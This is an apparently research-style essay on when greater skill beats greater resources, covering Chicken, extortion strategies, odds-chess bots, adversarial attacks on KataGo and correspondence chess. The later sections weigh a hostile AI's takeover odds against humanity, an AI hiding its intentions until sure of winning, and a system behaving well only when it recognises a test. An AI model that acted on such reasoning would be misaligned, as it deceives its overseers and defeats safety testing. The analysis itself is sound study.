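The limits are necessary because an opponent might punish the player's first move forever, and the player would find this out too late to choose differently. Even a forgiving opponent can take a very long time to figure out. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang describe a simple machine for the prisoner's dilemma that defects until the other player enters a password, which is a particular sequence of cooperations and defections. After that, it lets the other player exploit it for as long as they like. For any method of searching, there is some 20-move password that the player will not find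 in the first million rounds. The machine needs only 21 internal states, yet even a player with unlimited intelligence has no better way to find the password than trying sequences.

This does not happen in matching pennies, where Fortnow and Whang give an efficient method that learns to beat any such machine fairly quickly. A matcher who predicts the machine's choice wins exactly one point, whether that choice is heads or tails, so the machine cannot reward or punish earlier moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can earn up to 4 points if the machine cooperates but no more than 1 if it defects, so predicting the machine's next move is much less valuable than knowing how to get it to cooperate.

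### When prediction harms the predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, race towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. The payoffs below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's payoff listed first.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A can predict B's move perfectly, and B knows it. If B swerves, A will foresee this and drive straight, so B gets 2. If B drives straight, A will foresee that and swerve to avoid a crash, so B gets 4. B therefore drives straight, and A swerves and gets 2. The political scientist Steven Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience and discusses it in *Superior Beings* (1983, reissued 2007), a book about how an all-knowing being would fare in games against ordinary people.

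A loses because B knows about the predictions. If we treat the ranks as points and neither driver can predict the other, each swerves half the time and averages 2.5 in the equilibrium where both behave alike. If A could secretly predict a B who still swerved half the time, A would get 4 when B swerved and 2 when B didn't, for an average of 3. Once B learns of A's ability, A's payoff drops to 2. A would do better to hide the ability or to commit first, for example by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which gets A 4 if B sees it in time.

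Imperfect prediction can produce the same effect, and greater accuracy can make it worse. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, analyse a predictor who is right with probability p and always acts on the prediction. Apply their model to Chicken, but let a crash cost each driver 100 points. B then averages 4p − 100(1 − p) by driving straight and 2p + 3(1 − p) by swerving. Driving straight is better only if p is above about 0.981. If A is right 97% of the time, B swerves and A averages 3.97. If A improves to 99%, B starts driving straight, and A's average falls to 0.98. (A could avoid the occasional crash by always swerving, but would still get only 2.)

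Extra information can't hurt a player this way in a zero-sum game, because the player can always ignore it and play the equilibrium strategy, which is safe whatever the opponent believes. In Chicken, A can also ignore its predictions, but this helps only if B believes that A will ignore them. B has good reason to doubt that, because once B is certain to drive straight, A's best move is to swerve.

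There are 78 essentially different games in which two players have two actions each and rank all four outcomes without ties. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of the book, Brams finds that six of them, including Chicken, are vulnerable to the paradox. In two more, the ordinary player can still do better than the all-knowing one, but without getting its own best outcome.

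In other games, a good predictor helps both sides. Imagine a borrower who can be honest or cheat, and a bank that can lend or refuse. The borrower's ranking comes first:

| | Bank lends | Bank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower is honest | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Borrower cheats | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Cheating is better for the borrower whether or not the bank lends, so a bank that can't tell who will cheat refuses the loan. With outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), the borrower then gets 2 and the bank gets 3. Suppose instead that the bank predicts the borrower's choice correctly with probability p and lends only when it predicts honesty. If the ranks are treated as points, honesty gives the borrower an average of 3p + (1 − p) and cheating gives 2p + 4(1 − p), so honesty is better for the borrower when p is above 3/4. With a perfect predictor, the borrower gets 3 and the bank gets 4, so both are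 better off. This is one of eight games in which Brams and Kilgour find that good prediction makes a cooperative outcome stable when it otherwise wouldn't be.

Small differences in what the parties want can determine which group a real conflict belongs to. Brams and Kilgour argue that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was one of the eight, though many writers treat it as Chicken. In Chicken, President Kennedy would have preferred an air strike on a retreating opponent to a compromise. Brams and Kilgour argue that he preferred the compromise, because he offered to lift the blockade and not invade if the Soviets removed their missiles.

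### The advantage of being too simple to adapt

B's advantage in Chicken comes from knowing that A will adjust. A player who cannot adjust can have the same advantage. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, study a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning power and one restricted to strategies that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can carry out. They assume that the machine can always return to any state from any other, which rules out permanent punishment. The unlimited player then has a strategy that is best whichever machine it faces. Roughly, it learns how the machine works and then plays the best reply.

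The weaker player can exploit this by choosing a machine whose best reply suits the weaker player. Gilboa and Samet, whose paper is subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak", describe the result as blackmail. In repeated Chicken, the simplest such machine has one state and always drives straight. An unlimited opponent soon works this out and swerves from then on, so the machine's average payoff is close to 4 and the opponent's is close to 2. The same machine would do badly against an opponent that refused to swerve or failed to work out the machine's strategy.

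In a repeated zero-sum game, simplicity has no such benefit. Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can hold the weaker player, whatever machine it uses, down to the minimum it could have guaranteed itself. A more capable side's advantage should therefore be more dependable when interests are completely opposed than when both sides want to avoid some outcome.

### Can rational players learn to predict each other?

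Even if both sides are excellent reasoners, they may be unable to predict each other. Foster and Young illustrate this in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) with a version of matching pennies in which the prizes are snacks. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips. They play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

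Suppose A predicts that B will probably show tails, so A shows tails for certain. If B is a good predictor, B foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random. A perfectly rational player randomizes only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. For example, if B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, B's liking for the snacks must make heads and tails equally good for B at exactly that probability. When tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

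The full theorem also covers players who plan far ahead, and it holds for any starting beliefs and any method of learning. It has four main conditions:

- Both players choose exactly the best plan, given their predictions.
- Chance sets each player's payoffs once, before the start, from a continuous range.
- Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's.
- The players can learn about each other only by watching what they do.

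In some games that meet these conditions, the players' predictions are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, however long they play. Foster and Young note that average behaviour can settle near the equilibrium even when the players can't predict each other's next move, so an outsider may still be able to forecast how often each player shows heads over the long run.

The theorem offers a weak player little reassurance. It does not apply if the stronger side can read the weaker side's plans, can inspect its software, or already suspects a habit it has. Foster and Young cite an earlier proof by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that rational players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are using. Foster and Young's theorem does show that two highly capable systems, each trying to outguess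 the other, need not get better at predicting each other with experience.

### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that one player can force an unfair split of the gains from cooperation without predicting anything. An extortion strategy looks only at the previous round. With the payoffs used above, one example cooperates with these probabilities:

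| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 0.5 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0.3 |
| Both defected | 0 |

With these numbers, the extortioner's long-run average payoff exceeds 1 by twice as much as the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent always defects, both get 1. If the opponent always cooperates, it gets about 2.14, the most anyone can get against this strategy. The extortioner then gets 3.29, more than the 3 it would earn if both always cooperated.

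A player who adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will therefore end up cooperating fully with the extortioner. According to Edge's 2012 feature on the paper, Dyson summed up the winning strategy as "go to lunch", because the extortioner sets its probabilities once and plays on without revising them, much like the machine that always drives straight.

Press and Dyson recognised one exception, an opponent who understands what the extortioner is doing. The contest then becomes an ultimatum game, where one side proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. If the victim defects until the terms improve, the victim loses about 1.14 points a round and the extortioner loses 2.29. *Outlearning extortioners* develops this idea into "unbending" strategies, which can push an extortioner who adapts towards a fairer split, but not one whose strategy is fixed.

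Extortion also does poorly when successful strategies spread through a large population. Two extortioners soon defect against each other and never stop, so they earn 1 point a round, while two steady cooperators earn 3. As extortioners become common, they meet each other more often and their average score falls. Extortion can help cooperation get started in a population of defectors, but it doesn't last there. It holds up better in very small populations, where outscoring a few rivals matters more than earning a high score. When two separate populations evolve against each other, extortion benefits the one that evolves more slowly, because its behaviour is in effect a commitment that the faster population adapts to.

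People give in to extortion in at least some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. When the game was long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs outscored the generous ones. Once the players had time to learn, they cooperated about as often with both. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. Knowing that the opponent was a machine may have given players less reason to hold out, since refusing a bad deal makes sense only if the other side might offer a better one.

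## How far can better play make up for fewer resources?

The less skilled side in a contest sometimes has more resources, such as money, soldiers or chess pieces. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. If a program playing without a rook scores 50% against players rated 2400, the missing rook offsets the program's greater skill. Results at different handicaps therefore give a rough exchange rate between skill and material. Players conventionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

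### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines. titotal estimated their rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. The Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of less than one point in a million games played with equal material.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
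|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Both bishops | About half the games won |
| Rook | About 20 losses before the first draw, then 30 more games before the first win |
| Knight | No wins in a few games |

titotal's method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, the amateur starts with 39 points against 30, which is 30% more. Once both sides have traded off all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

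The missing rook helped titotal much less than the missing bishops, though the two handicaps differ by only a point in standard piece values. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. By the time titotal's extra rook came into play, Stockfish had generally won back most of its deficit.

### Playing for mistakes

Stockfish's search approximates equilibrium play. A side that starts without its queen loses against perfect play whatever move it chooses, so equilibrium play gives it no reason to prefer moves that a human would find hard to answer.

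Suppose an engine in a lost position has two moves. The first keeps all its material but allows a trade of rooks, after which a human opponent wins 98% of the time. The second gives up a pawn but complicates the position, so that the opponent must find five difficult moves in a row to win. If the opponent finds each one with probability 0.9, they find all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5 = 0.59). A perfect opponent wins either way, so the engine loses nothing by choosing the second move. In the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), the grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman makes the same point about real games, writing that if two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one has the higher expected result against the actual opponent.

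Kaufman helps run a family of programs that play this way. They are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the ideas behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, and they play anyone who challenges them on the website Lichess. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives examples of their style, such as retreating to avoid trades, even when this worsens their position, and choosing odd pawn structures that few people have experience playing.

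Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes how the bots improved in several steps. The first version was ordinary Leela with a "contempt" setting, which makes the engine expect weaker replies. Volunteers then trained new networks on 100,000 to 500,000 games in which Leela started without a piece against a network that imitates human play. Because each side always played the same colour, each new network learned odds play for one colour and human play for the other.

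The third step changed the search. An ordinary Leela search examines a position many times and looks more often at the replies that turn out to be best. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) stops this adjustment early, but only for the opponent's moves. Suppose that in the first ten looks at a position, the program considers the opponent's natural-looking capture eight times and the quiet move that refutes the program's trap twice. From then on it treats the capture as four times as likely as the quiet move, however bad the capture proves to be, while it continues to improve its own moves.

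Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Under the ordinary method, more calculation eventually made the program worse. A deeper search found the answer to each trap, and because the method assumes that the opponent will find it too, the program went back to playing like a normal engine. Under the new method, extra calculation kept helping. Joshi reports that the change raised the bots' ratings against humans online by about 150 points.

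Relying on an opponent's mistakes is riskier in a level position than in a losing one, where there is no draw to give up. When Joshi had the program play itself from the normal starting position, most games under ordinary search were draws. At the most extreme setting of search-contempt, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to 1, because both sides were playing moves that are good against weak opponents but may be objectively bad.

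The bots exploit general human weaknesses. According to a comment under Kaufman's name, quoted in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, they don't adjust for the clock or for who is playing. They play as if everyone given the same handicap were equally strong, so there is probably room for improvement.

### Results against masters and grandmasters

Before networks were trained specially for odds games, the best result in slower games against grandmasters by an engine playing without one of its knights was Komodo Dragon's combined 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the new Leela network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move.

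The results in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, were more lopsided. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, played 16 games against Leela at knight odds, with 3 minutes each plus 2 seconds a move. He won the first, drew two and lost 13 (McShane 2025, *Man and machine*, in *The Spectator*). According to Kaufman (2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*), other players in the world's top 50 had done much worse, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win. Kaufman suggested rook odds as the right handicap for Nakamura in blitz, but Nakamura then lost at rook odds too, by 9.5 to 4.5 (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

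The best evidence from slow games comes from 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players faced the bots at a club in Jerusalem at classical speed, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the bot started without a rook in 31 of the 38 games, of which it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents in these games had an average rating of 2166, so its performance rating, the rating at which the Elo formula would have predicted its score, was 2321. The bot played at blitz speed on Kaufman's home computer, with up to 12 games going at once.

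With only 31 games, luck alone could have moved the 2321 rating by more than a hundred points in either direction. Most of the players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings suggest. The bot also tends to accept an early draw by repetition when its opening goes badly. Both of these would make 2321 an underestimate.

Lichess calculates a player's accuracy by checking each move with Stockfish. No one in Jerusalem won a game with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Kaufman concludes that winning with an extra rook requires near-perfect play. This probably overstates the difficulty, because Lichess bases the score on how much each move reduces a player's estimated chance of winning. A player who starts with a nearly certain win and keeps it throughout will score close to 100%, even with clumsy moves. The defeats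 at 90% to 92% are better evidence of how few errors the bot needed to win.

### Time and practice

Kaufman compares the Jerusalem result with the rook-odds bot's blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. The bot won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against an average rating of 2714. Its performance rating was 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. The bot moved quickly in both settings, so most of the gap must come from the humans having more time in Jerusalem. In ordinary chess, the difference between blitz and classical play is usually estimated at about 500 points.

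The grandmaster Awonder Liang's results against Leela at knight odds show a similar pattern. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives his record as 1 win, 7 draws and 6 losses. He scored 20% in the ten blitz games, with 4 draws and 6 losses, and 62.5% in the four other games. Another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, then won an eight-game classical match at the same odds. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman says the match was close enough that beating grandmasters at classical speed is a realistic near-term goal for Leela.

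In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore the bot over 30 consecutive blitz games in which the bot started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of which gave each player 3 minutes and no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Humans needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the bot, so this gave them over a minute more per game. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, had a losing record on his first day but eventually won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14.

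Xiong said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. But his win doesn't prove he was the better player at those odds. If every game had been a coin toss, he would have scored at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five, and he was one of many who tried. The bot's performance rating was over a hundred points lower in games with the extra second, but most players in those games had already practised at the faster speed, so the drop could have come from practice, the extra time or both.

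The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves little, because people make blunders in it that they would never make with an hour to think. Kaufman (2026) replies in *Queen for Knight challenge* that titled players rarely agree to play long games for small prizes, and that it is harder to detect when someone secretly uses an engine in long games. He accepts that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time controls.

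Another programmer, Blass, in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, expects top players who score 50% at some handicap to learn from the games and do better in a rematch. That is plausible because the bots don't learn during a match, although their developers change them between matches. When Nakamura lost at rook odds, he had a larger handicap in his favour, but the bot was also running on upgraded hardware. Kaufman's next challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with the bot missing both knights and the time control back to 3 minutes without added time. Kaufman expected that winning would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

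### What is a piece worth?

Kaufman's published estimates and results suggest the following break-even points, at which a human would score about 50%:

| Bot's handicap | Speed | Human's approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical | 2600 |
| Rook | Classical | 2400 |
| Two knights | Classical | 2000 |
| Queen for knight | Blitz | 2580 |
| Queen | Blitz | Close to 2400 |

A rating of 2400 is typical of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. The figure for two knights is the least certain, because the bot performed at only about 1750 to 1800 over five games in Jerusalem, which Kaufman blames on strong, underrated juniors. He adds about 100 points to the knight and rook figures when the pieces start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless. Halving the main thinking time has about the same effect.

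These results have also led Kaufman to revise the conventional piece values. At the start of a game, he now counts a knight as 3 pawns, a bishop as 3.5, a rook as 4 and a queen as 8. The low value for the rook fits titotal's experience.

An extra piece also helps strong players more than weak ones. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an International Master, 600 when an 1800 player faces a 2400, 300 when an 1100 player faces a 1400, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players give pieces away by accident so often that starting with one more makes little difference.

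### From the chessboard to the world

titotal wrote the essay in response to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared a fight between humanity and a highly capable AI to a game between an amateur and a grandmaster, and argued that the details don't matter because the weaker side can't expect to win. titotal replies that an amateur can beat even Stockfish, given an extra queen. If people caught a hostile AI early, it might have to face the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity and computers.

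The later bots undermine titotal's numbers. A player rated 1100 was able to beat Stockfish without its queen, while beating Leela without its queen in blitz takes a rating close to 2400. Some of that difference comes from the shorter time limit, but much of it comes from building a program for the task. The estimate based on an engine that wasn't built to exploit people was therefore much too favourable to the humans, and estimates based on today's AI systems could be wrong in the same way. The principle still holds that some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome, since a chess player with only a king cannot win.

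In several ways, chess is harder on the humans than a real conflict would be. An odds player sits alone, against a clock, and may not ask for advice or use an engine. A government under attack can call in experts and allies, use its own AI systems, and commit more resources once it sees how the fight is going. Losing also has no consequences for the bots, which have played over a million games. They lost six in Jerusalem, five without a rook and one without both knights. A plan that works only if the other side makes several mistakes is much less attractive when one failure could lead to a permanent shutdown.

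Other features of chess favour the human player. Both players see the whole board, and neither can invent a new kind of piece or persuade the other side's pieces to defect. titotal concedes that secrets, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side. The human player also knows from the first move that the game has begun and how far ahead they are. Some readers of the essay objected that a capable AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and that detecting such deception also takes skill.

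The amateur's best method, trading pieces, may not work outside chess either. It works in chess because each trade removes an equal amount from both sides and simplifies the position. A country defending itself against an AI might try to simplify by disconnecting its networks, but it could easily lose more from that than its attacker would.

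## Can an opponent find and exploit a superhuman player's weaknesses?

Odds-chess bots win by setting problems that people tend to get wrong. In the board game Go, a program that plays like a beginner has beaten one of the strongest players in the world in the same way.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it.

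KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. With 512 visits, which means it examines roughly 512 positions before each move, KataGo's estimated rating is over 600 points above the best human's.

### Training against a frozen opponent

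Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. The method works as follows:

1. Start the adversary with a random network and an early, weak version of KataGo as its opponent.
2. Whenever the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
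3. After each batch of games, train the adversary on its own moves only, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, switch to a stronger version of KataGo, and later to the same version with more search.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass in positions that KataGo had lost under the scoring rules, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

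A new adversary, trained the same way against the repaired KataGo, found a different weakness. Its training took about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo, and about 14% as much computing.

### The ring

The new adversary first builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary builds a wall around the ring. It then fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

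KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. It has many opportunities to escape, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might find the saving moves.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
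| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move in these games. At 10 million visits, KataGo would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

More search helps KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, picked ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But after training against deeper searches, the adversary set its traps further ahead, and the average gap between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion.

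Pelrine then learned the method from records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that the researchers did not run. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

Other people have since used the ring to beat several other top programs. The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A person who understood the idea could adapt it to a new opponent better than the program that found it.

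### Three attempts at a repair

One participant in the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wondered whether KataGo had one or two faults that extra training could remove, or whether someone would always find a new attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by trying three kinds of defence and training a new adversary against each defended program.

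| Version of KataGo | Visits | Won by the new adversary | Adversary's training cost, as a share of its target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
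| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(By the same accounting, the original ring attack cost 10% as much as its target, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate for KataGo's own training.)

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began setting up a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08%, with a ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

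The same thing happened after Tseng and colleagues beat the December 2023 network. The developer added their attacks to the practice positions, and the adversary that had won 65% of games won only 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then retrained an older adversary to make a larger ring, which produced the 56% result at 65,536 visits. The retraining took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), compared with about 41,500 to train the May 2024 network.

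Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did much worse against deeper searches. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer explains that the rule rarely changes which move is best, and that the network had not learned that it matters in this shape.

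The researchers also ran nine rounds of training, in each of which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the latest KataGo. KataGo usually learned to beat the adversaries it had already met, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find new weaknesses took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to repair known ones.

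This defence made new attacks harder. A new adversary, trained only against the final version using about 5% as much compute as that version's training, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move but only 4% at 4,096. The extra training also made KataGo about 100 rating points weaker in ordinary play.

**A different network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might process groups too locally to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of a top professional but lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring adversary. The 467% in the table mostly reflects how little training the transformer had received. Retraining the adversary, counted alone, took less compute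 than training the transformer.

Pelrine also beat some of the defended programs by hand, and the transformer was the easiest to beat. Copying one narrow version of the ring took over 20 attempts against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but at 4,096 visits the larger ring worked on the third attempt.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have since released transformer networks of their own. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a 2026 announcement from a Go analysis service, reports that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is good evidence that they play better in the positions customers usually submit, but weaker evidence that they handle rings better, because the earlier transformer also played well and still lost to rings. A convincing test would train a new adversary against the new networks.

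Researchers have also looked for ways to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes a method called MADRID that searches for situations in which AI agents play badly, without training an adversary. If such methods work widely, they could also help defenders, since the computation needed to find attacks limited the nine-round defence.

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents devised attacks on a humanoid robot and defences against them, with both sides adapting over several generations. With no defence, 30 of 40 attacks stopped the robot from completing its mission. With a defence running, the robot completed its mission in only 11 of 90 trials against those 30 attacks. The attackers had an advantage even over defenders that adapted, although the agents ran 57 of their 253 practice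 tests against opponents that did not change.

### Why a strong player can be easy to exploit

A player's exploitability is the average score the best possible opponent could get against it, minus the value of the game, which is the average score when both sides play perfectly. If two Go players take turns to move first, the value is half a win per game. An adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo therefore means that KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 wins per game, out of a possible 0.5. The true figure could be higher, because a better adversary might exist.

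A rating can't show whether a player has an exploitable weakness, because it depends on which opponents the player happens to meet. A player that beats 999 out of 1,000 opponents and always loses to the last has an excellent average, even though it is as exploitable as a player can be. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had practised with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used the ring attack before.

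The adversary beats KataGo but is otherwise a weak player. A Go novice on the team, whom KataGo would beat every time, beat the adversary comfortably. The adversary also played 2,300 games on a public server and earned a beginner's rank.

This is a non-transitive cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar example, but *Intransitive Machines* (2018) points out that dice can form cycles too. Suppose die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. On average, A rolls higher than B five times out of nine, B does the same against C, and C does the same against A, so no ranking of the three dice can show which one is favored in every pairing.

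Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games such as Go and chess have both levels of skill and cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They picture each game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles among strategies of about that skill. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to play as badly as possible. It is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another, and narrows again towards perfect play.

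On this account, cycles should matter less as players improve, so it should be hard to find one that includes a program as strong as KataGo. A perfect player can't be exploited at all, and the ring attack suggests that KataGo is further from perfect play than its record against people implies. The account may still describe the opponents that players normally meet, since hardly anyone would play like the adversary unless they were looking for a way to beat KataGo in particular.

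A program that trains by playing itself can keep a weakness like this. According to KataGo's developer, rings of stones are rare in its practice games, and fights over them can take an enormous number of forms. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to these. Czarnecki and colleagues recommend training against a varied population of opponents, which should expose a program to more styles of play.

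More training of the same kind may not help. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer and a small convolutional network at several stages of training. Both became more vulnerable to the ring as they became stronger at ordinary Go.

### Who gets to practise?

Wang and colleagues gave their adversary unusually good conditions. It could play a million games, had no penalty for losing, faced an opponent that never changed, and could use that opponent's network to predict replies. Pelrine and others later won without most of these advantages, but only after the adversary had found the strategy they used. An attacker may therefore need easy access to only one system if others share its weakness. But some attacks don't work on other systems. The adversary that used the gift attack won no games against the original KataGo network or the transformer.

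Even a small risk of discovery makes practice on this scale nearly impossible. If each trial has a 1% chance of alerting the target, an attacker has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials unnoticed and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 1,000. The target can also change its behaviour after an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an adversary is still learning to beat it.

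Attackers can practise most freely when they can obtain a copy of the target. A criminal can buy the same alarm system that a bank uses, or download an AI model and test it in private. Spammers can send trial messages to their own accounts. However, a company that runs its AI model only on its own servers can watch for suspicious patterns of use and block the people responsible. A general planning an invasion, or an official planning a coup, may get only one attempt against an opponent they have never faced.

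The stronger side is often the one that gets to practise against its opponent. The odds-chess bots, for example, trained against imitations of people. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could likewise test which arguments persuade them. People also can't install a patch when someone finds a weakness in their judgement. The KataGo results are therefore poor evidence that humans would find the weaknesses of a hostile AI before it found theirs.

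An AI system's developers share one of the adversary's main advantages, because they can freeze a copy of the system and test it in as many staged situations as their resources allow. The system normally has no copy of its developers to practise on. KataGo made the same mistakes in testing as in public games, but a system that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

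## What happens to an advantage when rivals get the same tools?

A player who obtains a copy of a stronger player can practise against it or play its moves. Correspondence chess has let competitors openly do the latter for decades. Players have days to think about each move and send it by post or through a server, so a tournament can last for years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, allows engines, so everyone in the final has access to a program that plays far better than any unaided human.

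### The disappearing win

CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, publishes the results of the first 32 world championship finals. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the result of the 33rd.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
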